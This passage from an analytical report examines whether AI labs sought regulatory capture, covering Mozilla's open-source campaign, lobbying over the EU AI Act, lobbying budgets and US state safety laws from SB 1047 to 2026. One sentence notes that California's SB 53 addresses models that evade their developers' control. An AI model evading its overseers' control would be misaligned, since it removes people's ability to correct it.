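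Mozilla's next major campaign relied less on suspicion of the closed labs. *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (Mozilla, 2025), an open letter from companies and civil-society groups, argued that open source would help Europe control its own technology. Surman (2026), in *Mozilla President*, extended this argument to Canada and other middle powers after the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Mythos model. A country that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't depend on a foreign government's permission, whatever anyone believes about extinction. Surman also claimed that anyone can "look under the hood" of open-source AI, which overstates what most open-weight releases allow, because they omit information about training data.

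In July 2026 Mozilla joined Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz and other companies in signing an open letter against excessive restrictions on open models. The letter, which Microsoft published, repeats the 2023 statement's arguments that outside scrutiny improves safety and that relying on a few closed models concentrates power.

In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, defended the decision to sign. He argued that a closed lab's power to cut people off affects only its own customers, and that the people Amodei worries about "were never customers". The second claim is wrong, because the hackers in the Claude espionage case did use Anthropic's service. Krikorian more convincingly pointed out that many strong open models come from companies outside the US government's reach. An attacker who loses access to Claude can switch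 to one of those, so banning attackers achieves less as open models improve.

Krikorian wrote that his argument didn't require anyone to act in bad faith. He found it notable that the loudest safety arguments came around the time models became cheap, and attributed this to incentives rather than a conspiracy. The timing is weak evidence even for the influence of incentives, since Altman's early messages and the GPT-2 episode show that such warnings began before OpenAI had a product to sell.

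Mozilla still supports regulation. The Mozilla Foundation's undated petition *Add Your Name* asks for enforceable rules and for openness "with safeguards to prevent misuse". In Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (2026), Surman described a framework that treats openness as a matter of degree and does not prescribe one correct level for every system. He and his co-authors argue that safety depends on the whole system around a model, including its filters and the people who oversee it. This is more careful than calling openness "an antidote, not a poison", as the 2023 signatories did. It also points to the hardest problem with open weights, which is that whoever downloads a model decides whether it has any filters or oversight.

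## The EU AI Act and studies of industry lobbying

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, was the first comprehensive law on AI. Closed labs and open-weight developers both lobbied over its rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-4. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft asked for lighter rules, and the final law gave open-source developers a partial exemption. Researchers studying AI lobbying more broadly have also written mostly about attempts to weaken rules, which is nearly the opposite of what LeCun and Ng described.

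The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The proposal banned a few uses of AI and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as choosing whom to hire. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly, because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. Legislators had to decide how to divide responsibility between the company that developed a model and the company that put it to a high-risk use. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each took a position and then negotiated the final text.

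Businesses had the most access throughout. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (Goanta, Aletras and colleagues, 2023) reports that businesses and their associations sent 52 percent of the 303 responses to the 2021 consultation, while academic and research institutions sent 6 percent. In 2023, 78 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI were with corporate interests, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate influence. Some of the companies' lobbying papers show what they wanted, which these figures do not.

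### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft asked for

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, five months before the company released ChatGPT. They were worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In September OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper raising the same concern. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), Perrigo obtained records of the meeting and the white paper through freedom-of-information requests.

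OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. It wanted legislators to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. It also asked for exceptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions, and for permission to make quick safety updates to a model without waiting for a new official assessment. The version that Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and included an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions. "They got what they asked for," a campaigner at European Digital Rights told Perrigo. OpenAI may not have been solely responsible, since Google and Microsoft had also been lobbying for looser rules.

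In May 2023, the month he asked the US Senate for a licensing regime, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. He later withdrew the threat. His two positions conflict less than they appear to, because the EU's high-risk category covered uses such as hiring and exams, whereas he wanted licences for future systems with far more dangerous abilities.

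Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital-rights group, made a stronger criticism. OpenAI's white paper described the company's own safety measures at length and suggested that they should be enough to keep its systems out of the high-risk category. But Leufer said that companies like OpenAI refused whenever anyone proposed making such measures a legal minimum. The refusal he describes is hard to reconcile with the claim that large AI firms want regulation to shield them from competition, because a firm with that aim should have welcomed a legal minimum requiring measures it had already paid for and its smaller rivals had not.

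Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) uses minutes of Commission meetings and papers obtained from the Swedish government to describe what the larger companies wanted. Microsoft told the Commission to regulate the risk of applications "and not the technology". Google wanted rules only for the most capable models, and only when someone used them for high-risk purposes. Microsoft also tried to remove a requirement for independent experts. Microsoft, Google and Meta all opposed having to disclose copyrighted training material. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of provisions. Meta and Google wanted many of the same things, although Meta published the weights of its best models and Google didn't.

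Ng and Andreessen Horowitz were recommending much the same approach in Washington, saying it would protect small companies from large ones. But it can also shift costs onto small companies. If the duties fall on whoever applies a model to hiring, a start-up that builds a recruitment tool on GPT-4 has to comply and OpenAI doesn't. Large developers had an obvious interest in that outcome, though it would not have kept open models off the market.

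In October 2023 the negotiators considered placing the heaviest duties on a top tier of "very capable" models. By one estimate, this tier would have covered about ten developers, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Microsoft asked for rules on the most capable models only, and Google asked the negotiators to reject the tier. Neither request would have burdened small open-source developers.

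Corporate Europe Observatory thought large companies had benefited from talk of existential risk. In its view, the companies used the subject to get access to political leaders and make voluntary promises about the distant future, while distracting people from present harms. Whittaker had made a similar argument. But none of the lobbying papers the group quotes mentions extinction, so its claim depends on its interpretation of the politics.

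### Mistral's campaign

Mistral, the French open-weight developer, was a few months old and had 22 employees when it began lobbying on the AI Act. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, who had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. He had called for more AI regulation while in office, but later wrote that the European Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. He also helped to organise an open letter in which 150 European companies complained about the Act. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government.

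Mistral's representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department about two months after the company was founded, and dined with President Macron. Stanislas Polu, whose AI start-up Dust was also represented at the dinner, wrote that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the state make an announcement based on it the next. In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha, which wanted the Act to regulate applications but not models, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries in six months.

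France, Germany and Italy then opposed binding rules for general-purpose models. In December 2023, after 36 hours of talks, negotiators dropped most of the obligations Parliament had proposed for these models. The journalist Kalley Huang also attributed the looser rules to pressure from these governments, which argued that the restrictions would slow European developers without making AI safer. Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us".

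This episode comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture than anything Altman did in Washington. Identifiable companies lobbied for a change, had unusual access to the people who could make it, and largely got it. That doesn't prove capture, because France had its own reasons to want a national AI company, and people disagree about whether the stricter rules would have served the public. If this was capture, it was by a newcomer with open models, and it weakened the law.

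Two months after the deal, Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral and a plan to distribute its models. People involved in the negotiations had noticed that Microsoft and Google lobbied less towards the end, when Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. The timing is suspicious, but Mistral had its own reasons to want fewer rules.

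### The threshold and the open-source exemption

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. A developer can try to show that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the Commission can apply the label to a model below the threshold. The table lists the main duties.

| Duty of the developer | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
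|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure | No | No | Yes |

The exemption therefore spares open-source developers two kinds of paperwork, but it doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk. The licence must also let people use, modify and redistribute the model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence that restricts companies above a certain number of users doesn't qualify. Llama 2's licence would not have qualified because it set a limit of 700 million monthly users.

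Small developers with permissive licences gained the most, such as Mistral, whose first models met both conditions. Meta gained little. Its Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times the computing that the threshold allows, by the rule of thumb used earlier for Biden's order, so it would have lost the exemption under any licence. A developer that trains efficiently can build a much stronger model and still stay below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold.

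Closed labs got nothing from the exemption, but they benefited along with everyone else when negotiators dropped Parliament's stricter rules. In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory believed that GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold. If so, the threshold would have applied to one closed lab and no open developer at that time, though Llama 3.1 405B exceeded it four months later.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An open-weight developer couldn't comply with a recall, so releasing a strong open model could create legal trouble that a closed developer would avoid. The recall power is the part of the Act that best supports the claim about effect.

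The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For developers with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is. At a turnover of €50 million, it is 30 percent. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, and the developers it was questioning in autumn 2026 were OpenAI and Anthropic, but a small developer could reasonably fear the maximum.

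Companies kept lobbying after the Act passed. In early 2025 Meta criticized a draft of the code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the draft "regulatory overreach". Meta later refused to sign the finished code, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. Meta and Mistral had both released open models, so the companies didn't divide into open and closed developers.

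The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* (2026) traces the Commission's proposals to industry demands. Large companies again stood to gain from less regulation.

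### Interviews with policy experts

Wei and colleagues looked for patterns across American AI policy by interviewing experts in January and February 2024. They held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, and each took 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Four of the interviews were with experts from European or British organisations. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. The most common answers were:

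- Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss (15 interviews).
- Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners (13).
- Academic capture, for example by funding research (10).
- Information management, such as withholding facts about a model (9).
- Status, meaning the deference that officials show to technical experts and famous executives (7).
- Media capture, such as paying for articles or hosting events with news outlets (7).

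Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. One European expert gave the AI Act as an example, saying that companies had tried to widen its open-source exemption and raise its computing threshold. Most interviewees did not believe that companies had already captured American policy.

Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them were sceptical. One said that AI developers weren't yet seeking regulation to protect them from competitors because they hadn't managed to commercialise their products. Another thought that legal barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars. But the third, the former congressional staffer, suggested that large companies might want to write their existing practices into law so that competitors had to match them. OpenAI argued against something like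 this in Europe.

The interviews are evidence of what a small group of informed people believed in early 2024, before regulators in the United States, Britain or the EU were enforcing rules for general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues did not choose the interviewees at random, and found some through personal referrals. The first interviewee's argument about moats is also weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic earn billions of dollars. The researchers cite statements by Andreessen Horowitz and LeCun, and the Senate hearing at which Altman testified, as examples of accusations that seem to serve the accuser's own interests.

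### News articles and public comments

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 methods of capture, including lobbying, hiring former officials, breaking existing laws and retaliating against whistleblowers, and tried to count them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection that researchers had built up while discussing the subject. The other 75 were Reuters articles published around three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. Two people read each article separately, then resolved any disagreements.

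The team found 249 instances. Attempts to influence public debate and knowledge were the most common type, followed by evasion of existing law. In 49 articles someone also justified industry's position, and the researchers sorted these justifications into 11 recurring arguments. The most frequent was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15) and then appeals to national interest and competitiveness.

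None of the 11 arguments is that AI might cause a catastrophe. If closed labs had mainly been using fear to get regulation, that argument should have appeared, especially since 26 of the Reuters articles came from the months around the British safety summit, when LeCun and Ng made their accusations. However, the researchers expected companies to resist regulation and might not have recorded a warning about extinction as an argument for capture. None of their 27 methods is lobbying for strict rules to shut out competitors.

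Birhane and colleagues also define capture very broadly. Their list of methods includes sponsoring events and hyping a technology, and they found at least one method in 64 of the 75 Reuters articles. Wei and colleagues count influence as capture only when it leads to a policy that harms the public. The categories Birhane and colleagues used were also hard to apply consistently. The two readers of each article initially chose exactly the same methods for only 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues do not claim that the methods caused any particular law to change.

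*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US government consultations and proposed rules about AI to see whether businesses were overwhelming officials with technical material. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, civil-society groups and government bodies cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that industry captures policy through public comments alone. It could not examine private meetings, which the experts in the 2024 interviews considered much more important.

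The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, gives another account of how warnings about extinction could have served the industry. It argues that companies presented themselves as pro-regulation in 2023 and stopped when politics turned against regulation. In the meantime, governments' interest in existential risk had brought them closer to the companies and produced mostly voluntary measures, such as testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. This account fits the history better than the charge does, because voluntary measures, not a licence, followed the warnings. But the institute offers no direct evidence of the companies' intentions, and they could have acted as they did without planning any of it.

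### Lobbying budgets

Companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying the US federal government. Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than 226000 per day* gives these totals for April to June 2026.

| Company | Position on open weights | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Published the Llama models | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | Leading models closed; some smaller open ones | $5.3 million |
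| Microsoft | Sells access to both open and closed models | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | Closed | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | Sells chips; publishes some open models | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | Leading models closed; published gpt-oss | $1.2 million |

Anthropic and OpenAI together spent little more than half as much on lobbying as Meta. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, again the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (Axios, 2025) reported that the company had spent almost the same amount a year earlier.

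The two closed labs' lobbying spending is growing much faster. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic's nearly tripled to $3.53 million and OpenAI's nearly doubled to $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) points out that both had hardly any presence in Washington a few years earlier. LeCun's 2023 complaint about "massive corporate lobbying" by Altman, Hassabis and Amodei therefore fits only Hassabis's employer, Google. It would have applied at least as well to Meta, where LeCun worked at the time.

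These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, and for Meta and Google that includes privacy, online safety and taxes. They leave out campaign spending and state-level lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) estimates that lobbyists received almost $130 million in 2025 for AI-related work alone. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most.

The amount a company spends on lobbying doesn't show whether it wants more regulation or less. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from Ng's education company, reports that Nvidia increased its annual lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million while the government was blocking sales of its best chips to China. The article's list of the ten biggest technology lobbyists includes Meta, which develops open-weight models, OpenAI, a closed lab, and Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that had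 earlier accused closed labs of seeking regulation. According to the article, all three opposed state regulation of AI.

Anthropic is a partial exception. Its lobbyists worked on AI safety standards, cybersecurity and export controls in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Safety standards could burden open developers, and export controls on chips make it harder for Chinese rivals to train models. But the summary doesn't include what Anthropic asked for, and a standard can exempt small developers or be one that open developers can meet.

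In Europe, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on lobbying in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. SOMO, a Dutch research group that campaigns against corporate power, found that large companies also fund organisations that speak for small ones. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft help fund Allied for Startups, which denies that its sponsors influence its positions. During the debate over an earlier EU law, a group funded by Google sent members of Parliament voting recommendations on behalf of a list of small businesses. When journalists contacted the businesses, most did not remember signing. Large firms can therefore be the source of warnings that regulation will crush small firms, just as closed labs can be the source of warnings about dangerous AI.

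The European record seriously weakens the classic version of the charge. The EU was writing a binding law when closed labs were supposedly using fear to obtain one, and Mistral's success showed that it could be persuaded. OpenAI could have asked the EU for a licensing regime or strict duties on open weights, but the white paper and meeting records that Perrigo obtained contain requests for lighter treatment. Altman's proposal to the Senate remains the best evidence that a closed lab wanted strict rules, but he made it to a legislature that was much less likely to act.

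## State laws from California's SB 1047 to 2026

American states have passed AI safety laws while Congress has debated whether to allow them. California's legislature passed a strict bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, and the governor vetoed it a month later. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted narrower laws that mostly require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The closed labs often disagreed about these bills. OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic cautiously supported it. In the 2026 elections, donors linked to OpenAI and donors linked to Anthropic funded opposing campaigns.

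### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. From 2027 a state agency could change the operations threshold, but the cost threshold would rise only with inflation.

The cost condition would have mattered more as computing got cheaper. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second, a training run uses 40 percent of that capacity, and renting the chip costs $2 an hour. Then 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million, so the bill applies. If the rent falls to $1.40, the same run costs $97 million and the developer is exempt. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest well-known open-weight model at the time, was below the computing threshold, whatever its cost.

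Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, write a safety protocol, and publish a redacted copy of the protocol. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or harm of similar gravity. From 2026 the developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

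If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is up to $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones, plus damages. Because the penalty rose with the cost of training, it threatened small firms less than the AI Act's fixed maximum of €15 million.

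### Copies and modified versions

SB 1047 had to settle who answers for a model after other people have copied or changed it. Its definitions worked as follows.

| What someone does with a covered model | How the bill classed the result | Who counted as the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Copies it unchanged, or combines it with other software | Derivative | The original developer |
| Fine-tunes it (trains it further) for more than $10 million, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations | New covered model | Whoever fine-tuned it |
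| Fine-tunes it for more than $10 million, using less computing than that | Derivative | The original developer |
| Fine-tunes it for $10 million or less | Neither, read literally | The original developer, for the underlying model |

The last row looks like a drafting mistake, because removing a model's safeguards usually costs far less than $10 million. It would have made little difference, because a separate clause required the developer's tests to cover any later modification, including the removal of safeguards. A start-up that adapted someone else's open model on an ordinary budget had no duties as a developer under the bill.

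An open-weight developer could have met the shutdown duty. The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the training, the model and the derivatives "controlled by a developer", which excluded copies that other people had downloaded. The duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours was also manageable, because the 72 hours began when the developer learned of the incident. Developers would have had to make a model's actions traceable to the model only as far as "reasonably possible".

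The hard part of the bill was its rule on release, which prohibited making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or enable a critical harm. This rule also covered copies outside the developer's control. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) read the bill too generously when it described liability as applying to models that companies directly control. If a model could provide instructions for making a pathogen, only a closed lab could have cited its control over access as a safeguard, so it might have been legal to sell access to the model but illegal to publish it.

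That distinction reflects a real difference in risk, and it would have affected only models with dangerous abilities. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, which is roughly the marginal-risk test that Mozilla and the NTIA favoured. But other covered models did not count as "elsewhere", so a developer could not have defended an open release by showing that a rival's covered model already gave the same help.

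McCune wrote that SB 1047 proposed "banning open source" and that some versions would have affected individual coders and hobbyists. The final version did neither, and it reserved one of nine seats on a new oversight board for a member of the open-source community. His criticism fit earlier versions better. In the spring of 2024, a developer could reasonably fear having to shut down copies it no longer held, and the bill had neither the $100 million condition nor the $10 million one for fine-tuning. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, added protections on all these points over the summer.

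Wiener made other changes in August after Anthropic asked for them. He dropped a proposed new regulator, replaced a demand for "reasonable assurance" of safety with one for "reasonable care", and largely confined the attorney general's penalties to cases where harm had happened or was imminent. Anthropic, the only closed lab that ended up supporting the bill, had first lobbied to weaken it. A company that wanted a barrier to entry would be unlikely to do this, though Anthropic also had a reason to want weaker rules because the bill would have applied to it.

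### Who supported it, and why the governor vetoed it

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Ng and LeCun publicly campaigned against it.

| Who | Position on SB 1047 | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Against | The federal government should regulate frontier models |
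| Google | Against | The bill might hamper innovation |
| Meta | Against | It would discourage open releases |
| Anthropic | Cautiously for, after amendments | The benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Against | It would ban open source and hurt start-ups |
| Andrew Ng | Against | The law should regulate applications |
| Yann LeCun | Against | Developers should not answer for what others do with a model |
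| Elon Musk | Cautiously for | AI needs regulation, like any product that could endanger the public |

If closed labs wanted safety rules to hold back open models, SB 1047 was their best opportunity in the United States. Its release rule was the kind LeCun had warned about, and the legislature was willing to pass it. Yet two of the three companies he had accused of lobbying for such rules lobbied against the bill. Musk supported it, although his company xAI had published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024.

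The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. McCune called the votes nearly unanimous, which is an exaggeration. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

Newsom objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. He also said it could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous (GZERO Media, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*). In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he pointed instead to other AI bills, which dealt with existing problems such as deepfakes and misinformation.

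Newsom faulted the bill for covering only large developers, whereas venture investors feared that it would reach small ones. A law that followed his reasoning could have been harder on start-ups than SB 1047.

Wiener replied in a statement that voluntary commitments were unenforceable and that the companies now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. The blogger thezvi thought most of what Newsom had rejected was a requirement to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. This is a fair summary of the bill's paperwork, but it omits its rule on releasing models.

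### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the next round of bills relied more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the fight over SB 1047. Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but its main duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

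SB 53 requires all developers above the computing threshold, whatever their revenue, to publish a short report when they release a new model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. According to The New Republic, the law defines catastrophic risk as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, and also addresses models that evade their developers' control.

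An open-weight developer can meet all of these duties. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, and it does not stop a company from releasing a model that scores badly on its own tests. The framework has to describe how the company protects *unreleased* weights, so open developers do not have to explain how they protect weights they have published, a question they faced under Biden's executive order.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements instead, and Andreessen Horowitz and several trade associations opposed the bill.

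New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. This version was closer to SB 1047. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, and it prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered some models distilled from a frontier model for more than $5 million in computing, so it could have applied to a fairly small laboratory if that laboratory had also spent enough to count as a large developer.

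IBM and Meta argued that the New York bill would place unworkable burdens on small developers, PYMNTS reported. Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who co-wrote it, correctly replied that it would apply only to companies spending at least $100 million on training. Neither company is a small developer, and Meta had much more to lose from the bill's rule on release than the firms it spoke for.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it to resemble California's law. The amendments replaced the spending test with the $500 million revenue threshold and removed the prohibition on release. Large developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for one that poses no imminent danger. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois laws as covering transparency,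 safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Who the laws cover

A start-up with $40 million in revenue could adapt an open model for $2 million, or raise money from investors and spend $120 million training its own model with more than 10^26 operations. Meta and OpenAI, whose revenues are far above $500 million, could also train models of that size. The table shows which of them would have the full duties of a large developer.

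| Law or bill | Start-up adapting an open model | Start-up training its own | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | No | No, but some lighter ones | Yes | Yes |
| RAISE Act as first passed (June 2025) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RAISE Act as amended | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Massachusetts Senate bill (2026) | No | No | Yes | Yes |

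None of these rules would have imposed the full duties on the ordinary start-up in the first column. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have covered a start-up with enough funding to train a frontier model before it had many customers. Such a start-up could threaten OpenAI, so the investors' worry had some basis until legislators added revenue thresholds.

A revenue threshold especially benefits small open-weight developers, because a company that gives its model away may earn little from it even if it spent heavily on training. Meta is covered because its advertising revenue is large. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* estimates that only a few companies and models currently meet the thresholds, but expects that number could grow.

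### Sacks and Anthropic

On 14 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was principally responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of what AI was becoming.

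Amodei answered a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties, and that Anthropic had supported the exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers. He said Anthropic preferred a single national standard, but that states should not have to wait for one.

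The text of SB 53 supports Amodei on start-ups. Sacks was also wrong to hold Anthropic principally responsible, because Wiener had introduced SB 1047 with the backing of nonprofit safety groups, and Anthropic spent the following months trying to soften it. Amodei's answer was less complete on open-weight competitors. Many of Anthropic's start-up customers could switch to an open model, and a company can value its customers and still want them to have no alternative. But SB 53 doesn't make it harder to publish weights, so it would be a poor way to limit that competition.

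Sacks offered no evidence of Anthropic's intent. Clark's essay is weak evidence of a strategy, because someone sincerely afraid could have written the same thing.

### Illinois and Massachusetts

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic at first backed different bills in Illinois. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI supported one that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes. Anthropic's head of state policy, Cesar Fernandez, called this a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported a bill that required public safety plans and incident reports. If OpenAI's preferred bill was capture, it was the corrosive kind, because it would have protected large developers from lawsuits.

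Both companies then endorsed a third bill, SB 315, which passed the Illinois House unanimously in May and became law. It adds outside audits, starting in 2028, to California's requirements. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* took the endorsements as a sign that the companies did not expect the law to be onerous. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed the bill. OpenAI had fought similar laws, but according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, it now talked of "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows.

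OpenAI and Anthropic split again in July over rival bills in Massachusetts. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that the version Anthropic endorsed required independent tests for catastrophic risks and public reports of the findings, and let the attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version with none of these provisions.

Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reports that the state Senate attached strict AI rules to a $575.4 million economic development package on 24 July. Leading labs would have to let outside evaluators review their frontier models at least once every 120 days. 中财网, a Chinese financial news site, puts the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue and the maximum fine at $3 million.

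The audits in Illinois mainly check once a year whether a company is following its own safety plan (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). Under the Massachusetts proposal, evaluators would judge for themselves how dangerous a model was, but the state could not use their findings to halt development. Donnie Fowler of OpenAI compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection, and the Massachusetts review to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. He warned that the Massachusetts reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people. Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Google sided with OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

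Here a closed lab was asking for stricter rules than its rivals wanted, and a sceptic could cite this as support for the claim. It fits a suggestion by one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees that large companies might want their existing practices written into law. Anthropic already tests its models for catastrophic risks and can easily afford more tests. At a hypothetical $1 million per review, three reviews a year would cost a firm just above the threshold 0.6 percent of its revenue. They would cost Anthropic less than 0.01 percent, based on the annual revenue rate of $47 billion that Transformer reported it had reached by May 2026.

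But the competitors most affected would be OpenAI, Google and Meta, which can also afford the reviews. The reviews would be no harder for an open-weight developer than for a closed lab. Anthropic may gain from the bill even if it doesn't shut out open models, either by looking responsible or because a review delays OpenAI's releases.

The rules may not become law. The House had passed its version of the package 148 to 2 without any AI provisions (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Negotiators from both chambers were still discussing the package in early December. If they do not agree by 5 January 2027, the whole package fails.

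### Federal pre-emption

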